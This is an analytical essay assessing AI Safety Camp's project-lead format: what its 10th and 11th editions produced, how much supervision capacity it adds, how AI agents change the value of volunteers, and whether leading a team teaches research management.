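| Full paper | 4 | A test of whether language models revise beliefs consistently; Abram Demski's paper on his research approach |
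| Paper submitted to a workshop | 1 | Detecting deception from a model's internal activity |
| Post, report, notes or website | 9 | A series of posts comparing ways of understanding language models |
| Software, code or prototype | 4 | Code for attacking models over several turns of conversation |
| Poster, slides or longer presentation | 3 | A poster on the limits of controlling AI |
| Short talk only, or no finished research or product | 4 | A planned policy course with a form for people to register interest |
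| Links with no description of what they lead to | 2 | The project on wise AI advisers |

About one project in seven produced a full paper, four in all. AI Safety Camp reports that one was submitted to AAAI, a large AI conference, but names no journal or conference for the other three. One of those three has a link to OpenReview, which many conferences and workshops use for peer review, but a paper can appear there without having been accepted. The organisers also did not record whether the workshop accepted the paper on deception.

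The count probably misses later work, since several teams planned to continue, and the virtuous AI team hoped to publish three or more papers. But if the five advertised projects missing from the list produced nothing, the share of projects with a full paper falls from 15% to 12.5%.

The kind of output a project produces is also only a rough guide to its quality. The StopAI campaign is in the second-to-last row because it produced no research, but research wasn't its aim. Its two members handed out flyers several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people in San Francisco. A paper may also contain little that is new, while a short post can save other people months of work.

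*AI Safety Camp 11* summarizes what the teams in the 11th edition planned to do, but no public list of their results seems to exist as of early December 2026, more than seven months after the projects ended. The list of results for the 10th edition had already been out for three months by early December 2025.

### Did senior leads do better?

The organisers usually list each team's lead first, so readers can look up some of the leads. At least five leads in the 10th edition had been on teams in the 8th or 9th, so they are the closest thing to a group of junior leads.

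Two of these five led projects that produced papers. Sohaib Imran's team wrote the paper on how models revise their beliefs, and Łukasz Bartoszcze's wrote a survey of representation engineering, which means finding and editing the way a model represents concepts such as honesty. Kola Ayonrinde's team had a written summary of one member's work. The list has no finished product beyond a short talk for the other two, Benjamin Kolb and Marcel Mir.

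Two projects clearly had senior people in charge of the research. Demski's produced a paper, while Ellen and Anders Sandberg's project on the limits of control produced a poster and led to a workshop.

Two of the five junior teams and one of the two senior teams wrote a paper, which shows no difference either way, and a sample this small hardly could. Even the most lopsided result possible, in which only the two senior teams wrote papers, would be only moderately convincing, because chance alone would produce that split once in 21 times.

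The grouping is also approximate, because some of the five may have supervised research elsewhere before they led a camp project, and senior coauthors may have helped them. The subjects differ in difficulty too, as a survey is easier to finish in three months than a theory of how AI systems could trust each other. For a proper comparison, the organisers would need to record each lead's experience at the start and have outsiders rate the finished work without knowing who led it.

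### Do a few successes justify many failures?

Some supporters of the camp accept that many projects will achieve little. In a few areas, such as investing in startups, one large success can make up for dozens of failures. People call this a hits-based approach, and *AI safety undervalues founders* recommends it for AI safety if the field's main shortage is of ideas.

If each of 27 projects has a 5% chance of a major success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. If each has a 2% chance, it is 42%. A programme could therefore be worthwhile even if its projects look disappointing individually, provided that the successes are very valuable and the losses from failures are small.

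Kwa agreed that a small share of research does most of the good, but he drew a different conclusion, that an evaluator should add up the value of the research instead of counting the researchers the camp had produced. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the camp has had any large enough successes.

The best-known candidate is the 2023 project on standards for high-risk AI, which grew into AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, a member of the team, made the hits-based argument in a January 2025 statement on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page. Gil thought that without the project, the European standards, then close to completion, would be "a lot weaker", and Gil would have started working full-time in the field at least a year later. Gil was well placed to know what the team contributed but had an interest in its success.

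This case is weak evidence about junior leads because Koen Holtman, who led the project, already sat on the European committee that was writing the standards. He knew which text the committee lacked and could present the team's drafts to it. A second-year PhD student with the same idea and equally good volunteers would have had to find someone like Holtman first. The project does support giving volunteers to an expert who has more useful work than he or she has time to do.

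It also weakens the case for funding a wide range of projects, which is strongest when nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. If a grantmaker can tell, it is better to fund only those projects, as Habryka considered doing. A lead's seat on the relevant committee is a sign a grantmaker could notice. Habryka was apparently assessing the same edition, but it is unclear from his comment whether Holtman's project was among the few he liked.

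A failed project also uses up its team's time, which comes to 700 hours for a team of five that keeps to the plan. Most failed research projects do no further damage, but a clumsy public campaign could make people less willing to listen to others who work on AI safety, which was Barnett's concern.

Another worry is that many weak projects would lower the quality of the whole field. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that funders and more advanced programmes such as MATS can keep their own standards high. That would stop much of the weak work from going further, but other people would still have to review it, and the volunteers would already have spent their time on it.

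Anyone who relies on the hits-based argument should decide beforehand what would count as a success, and by when. Otherwise no number of failures could show that the approach isn't working, because the next edition could always produce a hit.

### Why the Arb study doesn't settle the question

The most systematic study of the camp is Holton and Yagudin's impact assessment for Arb Research. They looked at the publication records of 101 people from the 4th to 6th editions and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

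All three of those editions took place before the camp relied on project leads, so their results, good or bad, don't show whether the present format works.

We could learn little about the quality of projects from the study even if it covered the right years. Holton and Yagudin left out papers from a participant's camp project or its follow-up work because they wanted to know who had gone on to do other research. They also said they could not measure how good any of the research was.

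Kwa objected that the organisers had commissioned the study. Ellen agreed that this was a reason to take the findings "with a grain of salt", though Holton had no connection with the camp. Linsefors pointed to two evaluations that the camp had not commissioned. One was *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner's account of interviews with participants, but it is also about editions that predate the lead format.

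Repeating the Arb study for the 8th to 10th editions would be more useful. The new study should include the camp projects themselves, with researchers in each subject rating a random sample of them.

### Questions to ask about a finished project

Until someone does that, a reader has to judge projects one at a time. These questions don't require much specialist knowledge. The examples all come from AI Safety Camp's list for its 10th edition.

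1. Is there anything to check? Kolb's team tested two ways of limiting how hard an AI system pursues its goal, and reported that its versions of one method beat the usual method in both settings it tried. The only listed output is a short talk. Without the code or a full write-up, an outsider can't repeat the comparison or look for mistakes in it.

2. What result would have counted against the idea? Imran's team predicted that larger and more capable models would revise their beliefs more nearly as probability theory requires. It built a score for this and compared models from five families. If the score had stayed flat as models grew, the prediction would have failed, so the positive result means something.

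3. What did the team compare its result with? The team that built classifiers to detect deception compared them with the simpler option of asking another language model to judge. It found that the classifiers were competitive. A detection rate on its own would have told readers much less, because they couldn't know whether the simpler option did just as well.

4. How many cases does the conclusion rest on? One team found that GPT-2 relies heavily on punctuation in several of its layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and a Gemma model in none. Three models gave three different answers, so nobody should guess what a fourth would do. Another team simulated two people with identical values, saw one stabilise and the other collapse, and sensibly said that it needed more trials.

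5. Does the team report what went wrong? Alice Rigg's team, which studied the errors of a tool for analysing language models, described one set of experiments as inconclusive and said where it had got stuck on another. This is a good sign. If everything in a three-month project by volunteers apparently worked, a reader should ask what the team left out.

6. Did the team answer the question it started with? Bartoszcze's project was called "Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World", but its paper is a general survey of representation engineering. A change of topic can be a good decision, and the survey may be useful, but someone who backed the project to learn about safety in different languages would still be waiting.

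7. Has anyone outside the team used the result? The AI Safety Scientist team's template for steering experiments is now part of Sakana AI's official code for AI Scientist. That means someone outside the camp thought it worth including, though not necessarily that anyone has made a discovery with it.

8. Who supplied the research judgement? This matters to someone deciding whether to back junior leads in general. The author list and acknowledgements may show that a professor chose the question or fixed the design. If they don't, a short email to the lead asking who changed the plan, and why, will probably reveal more than the paper does.

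## How much supervision capacity the model adds

The argument for the model is that few established researchers have time to mentor, but many people could run one project they designed themselves, so an open call for leads should let more newcomers do research. During the 9th edition of AI Safety Camp, Linda Linsefors roughly estimated that after MATS had taken the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, there were still dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring.

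### Is the field still short of mentors?

After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS called mentor time its "limiting constraint", and 95% of its mentors said that taking another trainee would have slowed their own projects. But MATS also could not afford to admit as many trainees as its mentors wanted. It made room for about 18 more people by cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, so some mentors must have been able to take more.

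A year later, in their appeal for the 11th edition, the organisers of AI Safety Camp told donors that many programmes now trained newcomers and that the bottlenecks had "shifted to salary funding and org management". They still argued that donors should keep the camp going, because it was cheap, institutions might soon hire more people, and restarting it would cost more than sustaining it.

More recent evidence supports the part about management. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS found that technical organisations were short of senior people who could supervise others, even when they had the money to hire, so they looked for recruits who needed little supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field. It also found that senior researchers and research managers were scarce,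 while 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish technical fellowships in 2026. Zurek relied heavily on MATS publications, so the two sources are not independent.

Whether money is still short depends on who needs it. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a key shortage of people to assess grants. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, so some projects will still lack funding. AI Safety Camp may be one of them. In 2026 it was asking for up to $126,000 to cover the basic costs of its 12th edition, and planned to look for another organiser only if it raised $180,000.

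The shortage of supervisors is therefore real, and it affects newcomers both when they look for training and when they look for a job. Junior leads help only with training. If volunteers finish a project and then apply to organisations that have nobody to supervise them, the field gains trained people but few working researchers.

Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places empty. They seem to prefer this to lowering their standards. If so, the shortage is worst for people who fall below those standards, whom AI Safety Camp is willing to take. About a third of the applicants to its 10th edition got onto a team.

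### Four editions compared

| Edition | Projects | Participants | Organisers | Projects per organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8th (2023) | 14 | about 75 (estimate) | 3 | 4.7 |
| 9th (2024) | 29 advertised, 26 under way in January | 130 in January, 159 at the end | 2 | 13–14.5 |
| 10th (2025) | 32 advertised, 27 with listed results | 168 named | 3 | 9–10.7 |
| 11th (2026) | 27 advertised | no public count | 2 | 13.5 |

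For the 8th edition, AI Safety Camp (2023) named 12 leads and 52 team members on 12 of the 14 teams. (Thomas Kwa's count of 52 participants probably left out the leads.) The estimate of 75 assumes that the other two teams were of average size. In the 10th edition, six people were on two teams, and the figure counts each of them once. The camp had raised just enough to pay two organisers for that edition, but Robert Kralisch joined Linsefors and Ellen as a third organiser.

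The organisers don't appear to have explained the two counts for the 9th edition. The January figure may also have left out the leads, since 130 people plus one lead for each of the 29 advertised projects makes exactly 159. Alternatively, more volunteers may have joined late.

AI Safety Camp roughly doubled its number of projects between its 8th and 9th editions while its staff shrank. Applications to join teams barely changed, from 219 in 2023 to 222 in 2024, so a rise in demand can't explain the growth. The share of applicants who got a place rose from a little over a quarter to about half, which means the camp was taking people it would previously have turned away.

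However, the organisers had also halved the minimum commitment, from ten hours a week to five. At those minimums, about 61 team members in the 8th edition would have given 610 hours a week, and 130 in the 9th would have given 650. Some people surely gave more, but by this estimate the camp had twice as many newcomers doing about the same amount of research.

The comparison with the 11th edition is more encouraging. The minimum had returned to ten hours, and the camp advertised nearly twice as many projects as in the 8th edition, with one fewer organiser.

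The camp also produces some of its own leads. Six of the 27 projects in the 11th edition had a lead who had been an ordinary team member in the 10th, judging by the names AI Safety Camp published for each edition. Not all six were beginners, as one of them, Ananthi Al Ramiah, already had a doctorate. At least four more projects had someone who had led or co-led a team the year before. A programme that depends on established mentors can't replenish its supply of mentors this quickly.

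### Where the limit moved

Project leads took over choosing and directing the teams, but someone still had to help the leads. In 2024, AI Safety Camp called individual feedback on proposals "the biggest bottleneck in our system" and asked for volunteers to help with it.

AI Safety Camp's plans for its 11th edition give an idea of how tight this limit is. The camp told donors that two organisers could host 25 projects and three could host 35, or 12.5 and 11.7 projects per organiser. The third organiser would have cost another $30,000, or $3,000 for each extra project. The organisers eventually advertised 27 projects.

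Suppose each proposal takes an organiser four hours, including a call and several rounds of comments. The rejection rates for the 9th edition imply about 37 proposals, which would take 148 hours. Two organisers sharing this work over four weeks of revision would each spend 18.5 hours a week on it. Twice as many proposals would fill a normal working week and leave no time for communication and logistics, which already take up more than half of the organisers' time. Applicants for the 11th edition could each submit two proposals, although they could lead only one project.

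The camp therefore still needs experienced people, who are scarce. A useful reviewer has to understand the research, and Linsefors said in early 2024 that her job required both organising skill and knowledge of AI safety, and that most people who had both were busy. But the camp needs much less of their time than MATS does. In winter 2023–24 MATS had about one mentor for every three trainees, whereas an organiser at the camp who spends four hours on a proposal may help a whole team for three months.

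Getting more help from former leads, as the organisers promised to do for the 11th edition, would be a better way to accept more proposals than giving each one less attention. Early feedback is one of the main reasons to think an inexperienced lead can manage. There are more former leads every year, and they know which parts of a plan tend to go wrong.

### How many hours of supervision this adds

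In a team of five, each person works ten hours a week for 14 weeks, for a total of 700 hours: 140 from the lead and 560 from the four members. By the earlier estimate, running a team of this size takes six of the lead's ten hours a week. That is 84 hours of supervision over the 14 weeks, which leaves 56 for the lead's own research.

If all 27 projects in the 11th edition had teams of this size, the leads supervised 108 newcomers. They spent 2,268 hours on it, about as much as four people supervising full-time for the whole 14 weeks. That is a lot of supervision for a programme with two organisers, and it is cheap. The 2025 budget for 25 projects was about $61,000 excluding stipends, or roughly $600 per newcomer with teams of five.

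### What to subtract

Some of these hours would have gone into the leads' own research. This is probably the smallest loss, because a second-year PhD student's research time is less valuable than an established scientist's, and the student gets four people's help in return.

About a third of the projects advertised for the 10th edition are either missing from the organisers' list of results or show little output there. Their members may still have learned something, so subtracting a third from the estimate of added supervision capacity would be too harsh.

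The largest uncertainty is how many newcomers would have found a place elsewhere. In the comments on Remmelt Ellen's (2025) request for donations, *We don't want to post again*, John Salter asked about stipends and about what participants would otherwise have been doing. Linsefors estimated that stipends made up 76% of a fully funded budget but not much more than 20% of the value. She didn't answer the question about participants, and no survey of them seems to cover it.

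In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its trainees what they would have done if the programme hadn't existed. In response, 13% said they would most likely have done alignment research with a mentor anyway, and another 24% said they would have done it without one. Camp volunteers are usually less experienced, so fewer of them may have had such an option at the time, but newcomers had more programmes to choose from by 2026.

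Participants' accounts suggest a real effect, but most don't show how large it is. Tristan Williams, who led a project, reported that two team members went on to focus on AI safety and that at least one of them gave the project much of the credit, but Williams had no idea what would have happened without it. Lucius Bushnaq thought the camp had probably helped him get his first job in the field at least a year sooner, and JJ Hepburn estimated 18 months or more. Both joined before the camp relied on project leads. If their estimates are typical, the camp often gets people into the field sooner, which is worth less than adding someone who would never have joined.

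Nor is everyone on a team a newcomer. Kanad Chakrabarti, for example, was taking part for the third time.

The camp's 10th edition had about 140 team members. If 13% of them would have found supervision elsewhere, the camp added places for about 120 people, or 70 if half would have. Those 70 to 120 places equal 3% to 6% of the number of people finishing technical fellowships in 2026. A junior lead also can't give team members everything a senior mentor would.

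### The closest alternative

SPAR is also part-time and remote, and it advertised more than 120 mentors for spring 2026, over four times the number of projects in the camp's 11th edition. SPAR describes its mentors as professionals in the field, but some of them also lead projects at the camp. Ihor Kendiukhov and Joel Christoph, who both led teams in the 11th edition, were on SPAR's list for the same spring. Leads like these would probably supervise newcomers even if the camp closed, so the table overstates the capacity their teams add.

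The entry requirements of AI Safety Camp and SPAR seem to differ mainly for people with a good idea and little experience. Williams said they probably wouldn't have had enough experience to lead a project at SPAR, and was grateful that AI Safety Camp had judged their application largely on the idea. The camp still requires some research experience for research projects.

MATS is stricter still. When choosing mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered their research and mentoring experience and what trusted experts thought of them. It also asked how they would spend their time without its support. AI Safety Camp could ask its leads the same question and give priority to those who wouldn't otherwise supervise anyone, which would add more capacity with the same number of projects.

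### Would a lead get more done with AI agents?

The calculation so far treats volunteers' hours as useful research. That was a safer assumption in 2023 than it is now, because a lead can now hand much of the same work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that how they worked had "completely changed" in three years, and engineering teams were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own.

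One project in the camp's 11th edition already depended on AI agents. Its lead, Konstantinos Krampis, wanted to find recurring patterns in thousands of diagrams that trace how a language model reaches an answer. Going through them by hand was impractical, so the plan was for agents to collect and analyse them. A few years ago, a lead might have recruited a dozen volunteers to do this.

A lead with four volunteers spends six hours a week on them and gets about 34 hours of their work, not counting meetings. If the lead spends those six hours directing agents instead, the agents get more done once each hour of direction replaces more than about 5.7 hours of a newcomer's work. That threshold seems easy to reach for writing code, running standard experiments and making graphs. A newcomer may need all ten of their hours for the week to write a script that an agent writes in minutes, and the lead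 has to check the script either way.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because volunteers can use agents too, and four people with agents could try far more than one. But the people MATS interviewed had found that senior engineers use these tools much better than junior ones, who often accept bad code without questioning it. A lead with half an hour a week to review each member's work can't check five times as much of it, so the team produces more work but can't trust any more of it. A junior lead working alone with agents has a similar problem, and has nobody else on the project to notice a mistake.

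Volunteers are more useful than agents on some projects. One lead in the 11th edition planned to contact hundreds of groups that campaign against harms from AI, including artists, teachers and religious leaders. An agent can write the emails, but a teacher is more likely to win over other teachers. A lawyer or a nurse can also tell a lead how their field works in practice, which a model may get wrong. But on a typical coding project, a competent lead with agents and no team probably now gets more research done than the same lead with four beginners, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

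If that is right, getting more work done is no longer a good reason to recruit beginners for such a project. Training them is still a reason, because a lead who works only with agents trains nobody, but its strength depends on what the volunteers practise. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with good research judgement who can direct AI systems. These are forecasts from interviews, and MATS hadn't formally checked how well its similar report from 2024 had held up. Still, a volunteer who spends 140 hours writing routine code is preparing for work that may soon be hard to find.

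A lead who takes training seriously can let the agents write most of the code and give each member a small question of their own. The member decides which experiment to run, checks what the agents did, and explains at the weekly meeting why the others should believe the result. This will often be slower than the lead doing everything with agents.

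## Whether leading a volunteer team teaches research management

A project may train its lead as well as its members. If AI safety organisations are short of people who can supervise research, a programme that turned two dozen researchers a year into competent managers would be worthwhile even if most of their projects produced little useful research. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI Safety Camp does this.

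### What a lead practises

Much of a lead's work is also part of a paid research manager's job. ERA, a fellowship for research on existential risks, listed its research managers' main responsibilities in 2023 as scoping projects, setting goals and timelines, giving feedback, solving problems and helping fellows network. A camp lead does nearly all of this and also picks the team.

Leads practice some of these skills far more than others. The table assumes a lead who talks to each of four team members every week for 14 weeks.

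| Skill | Chances to practise | How the lead finds out whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping a project | Once, with several rounds of comments | The first experiments show whether the plan was realistic |
| Choosing people | Once, with perhaps six interviews | Only from the people chosen |
| Delegating | Most weeks | The work arrives on time or doesn't |
| Giving feedback | Up to 56 one-to-one talks | Only if members say so, or their work changes |
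| Stopping failing work | Once or twice, if at all | Rarely, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |
| Finishing | Once | The team publishes something or doesn't |

A lead can therefore get noticeably better at running a weekly meeting, but has little chance to improve at choosing people, because the next selection comes a year later. The total practice is also small, since the 84 hours of supervision estimated earlier for a team of this size is about two weeks' work for a full-time manager.

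The job title "research manager" can also mislead. In *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months*, a research manager at MATS explains that a trainee's mentor there handles the research, by default in one half-hour meeting a week. The research manager helps with everything else, including conflicts, career plans and sleep. A camp lead does the mentor's job and some of the manager's, but may neglect the latter because the research is the lead's own idea.

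That makes the camp a fairly easy way to find out whether someone likes managing. The same research manager doesn't enjoy doing research and considers wanting to help people the most important quality for the job. A lead who looks forward to the experiments but dreads the one-to-one talks may learn that they should stay a researcher, which is also useful to know.

### What paid managers do that leads don't

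The lead of a volunteer team has no say over anyone's salary or promotion, so they have to persuade people, which is good practice for managing researchers. But they never have to tell someone that their contract will end. Asking a volunteer to leave a project is unpleasant, though the volunteer doesn't lose any income.

Leads also have little long-term responsibility for people. A manager who keeps giving an employee easy tasks in spring may find by winter that the employee can't do harder ones, and has to deal with that. The lead's responsibility ends in April, before most such mistakes become obvious.

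The most serious gap is that leads have no manager. At MATS, senior research managers each lead a team of three or four research managers, whereas the camp's organisers give most of their help before the project starts. A lead could interrupt people in every meeting for 14 weeks without hearing about it.

One camp project did come with this kind of guidance. *AISC 2024 Project Summaries* (Pochinkov, 2023) lists a proposal by Linda Linsefors for two people to run the next Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event she had designed and run a few times. She offered to teach them as much as she could while they did all the work, and she wanted people who hoped to continue organising. According to AI Safety Camp, the project later received a $10,000 grant. The grant suggests that a funder thought the event worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much the two organisers learned.

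Paid managers also see more teams. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, from May 2026, recommends that researchers spend about three months as a paid research manager on a fellowship, managing five groups at once. A manager can compare five mentors' styles and see several ways for a project to fail. A camp lead sees one team per edition, so seeing five would take five years. Nell Watson has come close, with a project in each of the four editions from the 8th to the 11th.

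The contract has drawbacks that a camp project mostly avoids. The post, by someone who had managed six groups on another programme, admits that contract managers don't advance their own research and may lose momentum on it, and advises researchers to get a first-author publication before taking such a contract. For someone who hasn't published yet, leading a camp project may be the better choice, since the lead gets some management practice while working on their own question.

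### Do organisations want these skills?

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck". The job needs some knowledge of AI safety research, good interpersonal skills and management experience, and most people who want to work in the field would rather do research themselves. 80,000 Hours also expects experienced managers to become more important as organisations delegate work to AI, because someone has to check the output and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

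This assessment followed a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. MATS employs research managers and wants more of them, so Kidd knows the problem well but isn't neutral. MATS trainees estimated that they got 18% more done because of research management. By that estimate, a manager with six trainees would add slightly more than one extra trainee's work (6 × 18% = 108%). Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, considers it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value.

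Surveys of employers give a less clear picture. For *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of top organisations in the field about hiring. They said the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Research managers weren't on that list. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* listed chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers among the roles organisations struggle to fill. Directing four volunteers is only a small step towards most of these jobs.

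Job advertisements suggest that the demand is real but modest. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board. Management was among the main skills for 14%, and 4% called for both management and research. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, 11% called for both. Among 349 leadership posts, just over half called for management and fewer than one in ten for research. These figures don't contradict Kidd, because many senior posts never reach a public job board and a count of vacancies doesn't show which ones are hard to fill.

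Employers may also want evidence that a camp lead can't easily supply. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. They wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of their trainees, covering qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence. A camp lead usually has no mentor to write one. Team members can describe the lead, but an employer won't know how their standards compare with anyone else's.

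Some of the same interviewees complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Leads have an advantage here, because a camp lead who finishes a good project has done so with little supervision. That fits BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, in which employers wanted people who can own and lead work independently, with a record that may consist of a few impressive projects. But a good project is better evidence that the lead can work without supervision than that the lead manages people well.

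### From member to lead, and sometimes to organiser

At least six of the 52 team members AI Safety Camp listed for its 8th edition later had a project of their own at the camp. Henning Bartsch, Domenic Rosati, Rasmus Herlo and Jonathan Claybrough offered projects in the 9th edition. Benjamin Kolb and Sohaib Imran appear to have led projects in the 10th, judging by the order of names. Bartsch and Rosati had been on the same team of four members under Jacob Pfau.

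Some team members later became leads. Imran was on Robert Kralisch's team in 2023 and led a team in 2025. Ihor Kendiukhov, a member of that 2025 team, led a project on AI control in 2026. By then Kralisch had become an organiser and was reviewing other people's proposals. In 2025 Kuil Schoneveld was one of the 16 people on Autostructures, a project on new kinds of AI interface, and took over as lead for its successor in 2026.

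Some former leads went on to manage research elsewhere. MATS now employs Lovkush Agarwal, who led the AI Safety Scientist team, as a research manager in London. Eleni Angelou, who led a 2023 project on AI models for science, later led a group on the theory of interpretability for another fellowship, according to Angelou's web page *Technical*.

These career paths show that the camp gives people an opportunity to lead and that some of them keep doing it, but not that leading made anyone a better manager. Even if the camp taught nothing about management, we would see much the same careers, because people who already liked organising would still be the most likely to apply as leads, the organisers would still accept the more capable ones, and employers would still choose the best of those.

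Agarwal, a former lecturer, illustrates the difficulty. Around the time of the camp, Agarwal also took part in at least four other training programmes and worked as a teaching assistant several times. Any of these could have taught more about helping researchers than one camp project did. Kolb may have carried over knowledge of the subject rather than management skill, since the 2023 team and the project Kolb led in 2025 both studied soft optimisation.

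People also become research managers without first leading a volunteer team. Avery Griffin applied to the camp in late 2021, when established researchers proposed the projects. Griffin then joined MATS as a researcher and later became a research manager there. CBAI, which supports research fellows in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has looked for research managers with a background in research coordination, teaching or programme management.

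The lists are less useful for showing who stopped leading. Of the 12 leads named for the 8th edition, only four offered projects in the 9th, and two of those were the organisers Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen. The other eight may have found better jobs, run out of time or discovered they disliked leading.

A fairer comparison would follow applicants the organisers narrowly accepted and those they narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar at the start. If more of the accepted group were supervising people three years later, the camp probably made some difference. A single edition has too few borderline applicants for this, so the organisers would need to keep applicants' scores and combine several years.

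### What research on supervisors can add

Universities have long relied on inexperienced supervisors, but researchers have mostly studied the people they supervise. In *Toward a Holistic View of Undergraduate Research Experiences*, an exploratory case study, Dolan and Johnson (2009) instead asked PhD students and postdocs who mentored undergraduates about their motives, what they had gained and what they had found hard. The mentors reported intellectual and professional benefits.

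A case study like this can help identify what supervisors might learn, but it can't show how much they learned, because nobody tested them before and after or compared them with similar people who hadn't mentored anyone. A mentor who has spent many afternoons helping an undergraduate also has a reason to believe that the time was worthwhile.

Later work hasn't closed this gap. In *Postgraduate perspectives on mentoring undergraduate researchers for talent development*, Asif, Edison and Dolan studied the experiences of 32 postgraduates, but mainly to understand what mentors do for undergraduates. Even research on the undergraduates relies heavily on self-reports. In a review of 60 studies, only four directly measured gains in research ability or understanding.

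The most relevant opinion from AI safety comes from the MATS research manager who wrote the advice for newcomers. The manager had led a camp project and found it useful, but ranked two other part-time roles above it as preparation for the job. The first was mentoring for Algoverse, a research programme that gives mentors initial training, a detailed guide and weekly check-ins, and has separate experts for technical questions. The second was being a teaching assistant on ML4Good, an AI safety course.

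This ranking is only one person's, and Agarwal's profile lists nearly the same programmes, so the advice and the profile may describe the same person's career. But the reasons for the ranking are plausible, since Algoverse supplies the training and regular feedback that a camp lead has to arrange alone.

### How a lead can learn more from the same three months

The easiest improvement is for the lead to ask the team for anonymous feedback in week 6 or 7, while there is still time to act on it, and again at the end. The lead could ask what to stop doing, how long each person last waited for an answer, and which decision they would have made differently.

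Answers are hard to keep anonymous in a group of four, since the lead will recognise people's complaints and probably their writing. The leads of two projects can instead collect answers for each other and pass on a summary. Anyone who has quit should get the questions too, because they may have the most to say. At the next meeting, the lead should name one thing that will change, or people are unlikely to bother answering honestly the second time.

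A lead also needs someone experienced to talk to about the team. This is separate from reviewing the research, and a former lead may do it better than a famous scientist. Three half-hour calls, in about weeks 2, 6 and 11, would be enough to discuss problems such as a member who has gone quiet or a task that the lead keeps taking back. The calls would take about 40 hours in total for 27 projects. If each former lead advised two new leads, the organisers would need to find 14 former leads.

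The third habit is to write down important decisions before knowing how they turn out. In the invented project on models that back down, the lead might give the scoring code to a member who has never written any, and note an 80% chance that it will be ready by the end of week 4. The note should include the reason for the choice and the alternative the lead rejected. Without it, if the code is late, the lead will wrongly remember in April having doubted the choice from the start.

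Ten such notes can be enough to reveal overconfidence. If the lead gives each of ten separate tasks an 80% chance of being on time and only four are, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because with accurate estimates four or fewer would be on time less than 1% of the time. The lead should still judge each decision by what they knew when they made it. Having a beginner write the code may have been right even if it arrived late, provided the lead had allowed time for this and the beginner learned how to write it.

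### A simple test of whether leads improve

The organisers could measure what leads learn with two half-hour written exercises, one in December and one in April. In each, leads would read about four problems in a team and write what they would do that week. In one problem, a member has called a task "nearly done" for three weeks while two others wait for it. A strong answer is to look at the work with the member, find out what is blocking it, cut the task down and tell the other two when to expect it, while a weak one is to wait or to take the work away without asking.

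Two experienced managers would score each answer from 0 to 5, for a total of 20, without knowing who wrote it or when. Half the leads would start with one set of problems and half with the other, so that an easier set in April wouldn't be mistaken for progress. Asking leads to rate their own skill would be simpler but less reliable, because someone who has never managed people may rate themselves lower in April than in December, after learning how hard it is.

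One team member from each project should take the same exercises, so that the organisers can compare leads' improvement with that of people who also spent three months on a team and got used to the test. If there were 27 leads and 27 members, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the groups' average changes would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Combining three editions would reduce this to about 1.2 points. If both managers scored all 108 papers from one edition at five minutes each, they would spend 18 hours in total.

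People who know the right answer don't always act on it, so the organisers could also ask all team members in weeks 4 and 12 about the past fortnight, including whether the lead had commented on their work and whether they knew what to do next. Those answers could improve partly because the team has got used to working together. But if leads' written scores rise while their members still wait a week for a reply, the leads have learned to describe good management without practising it.
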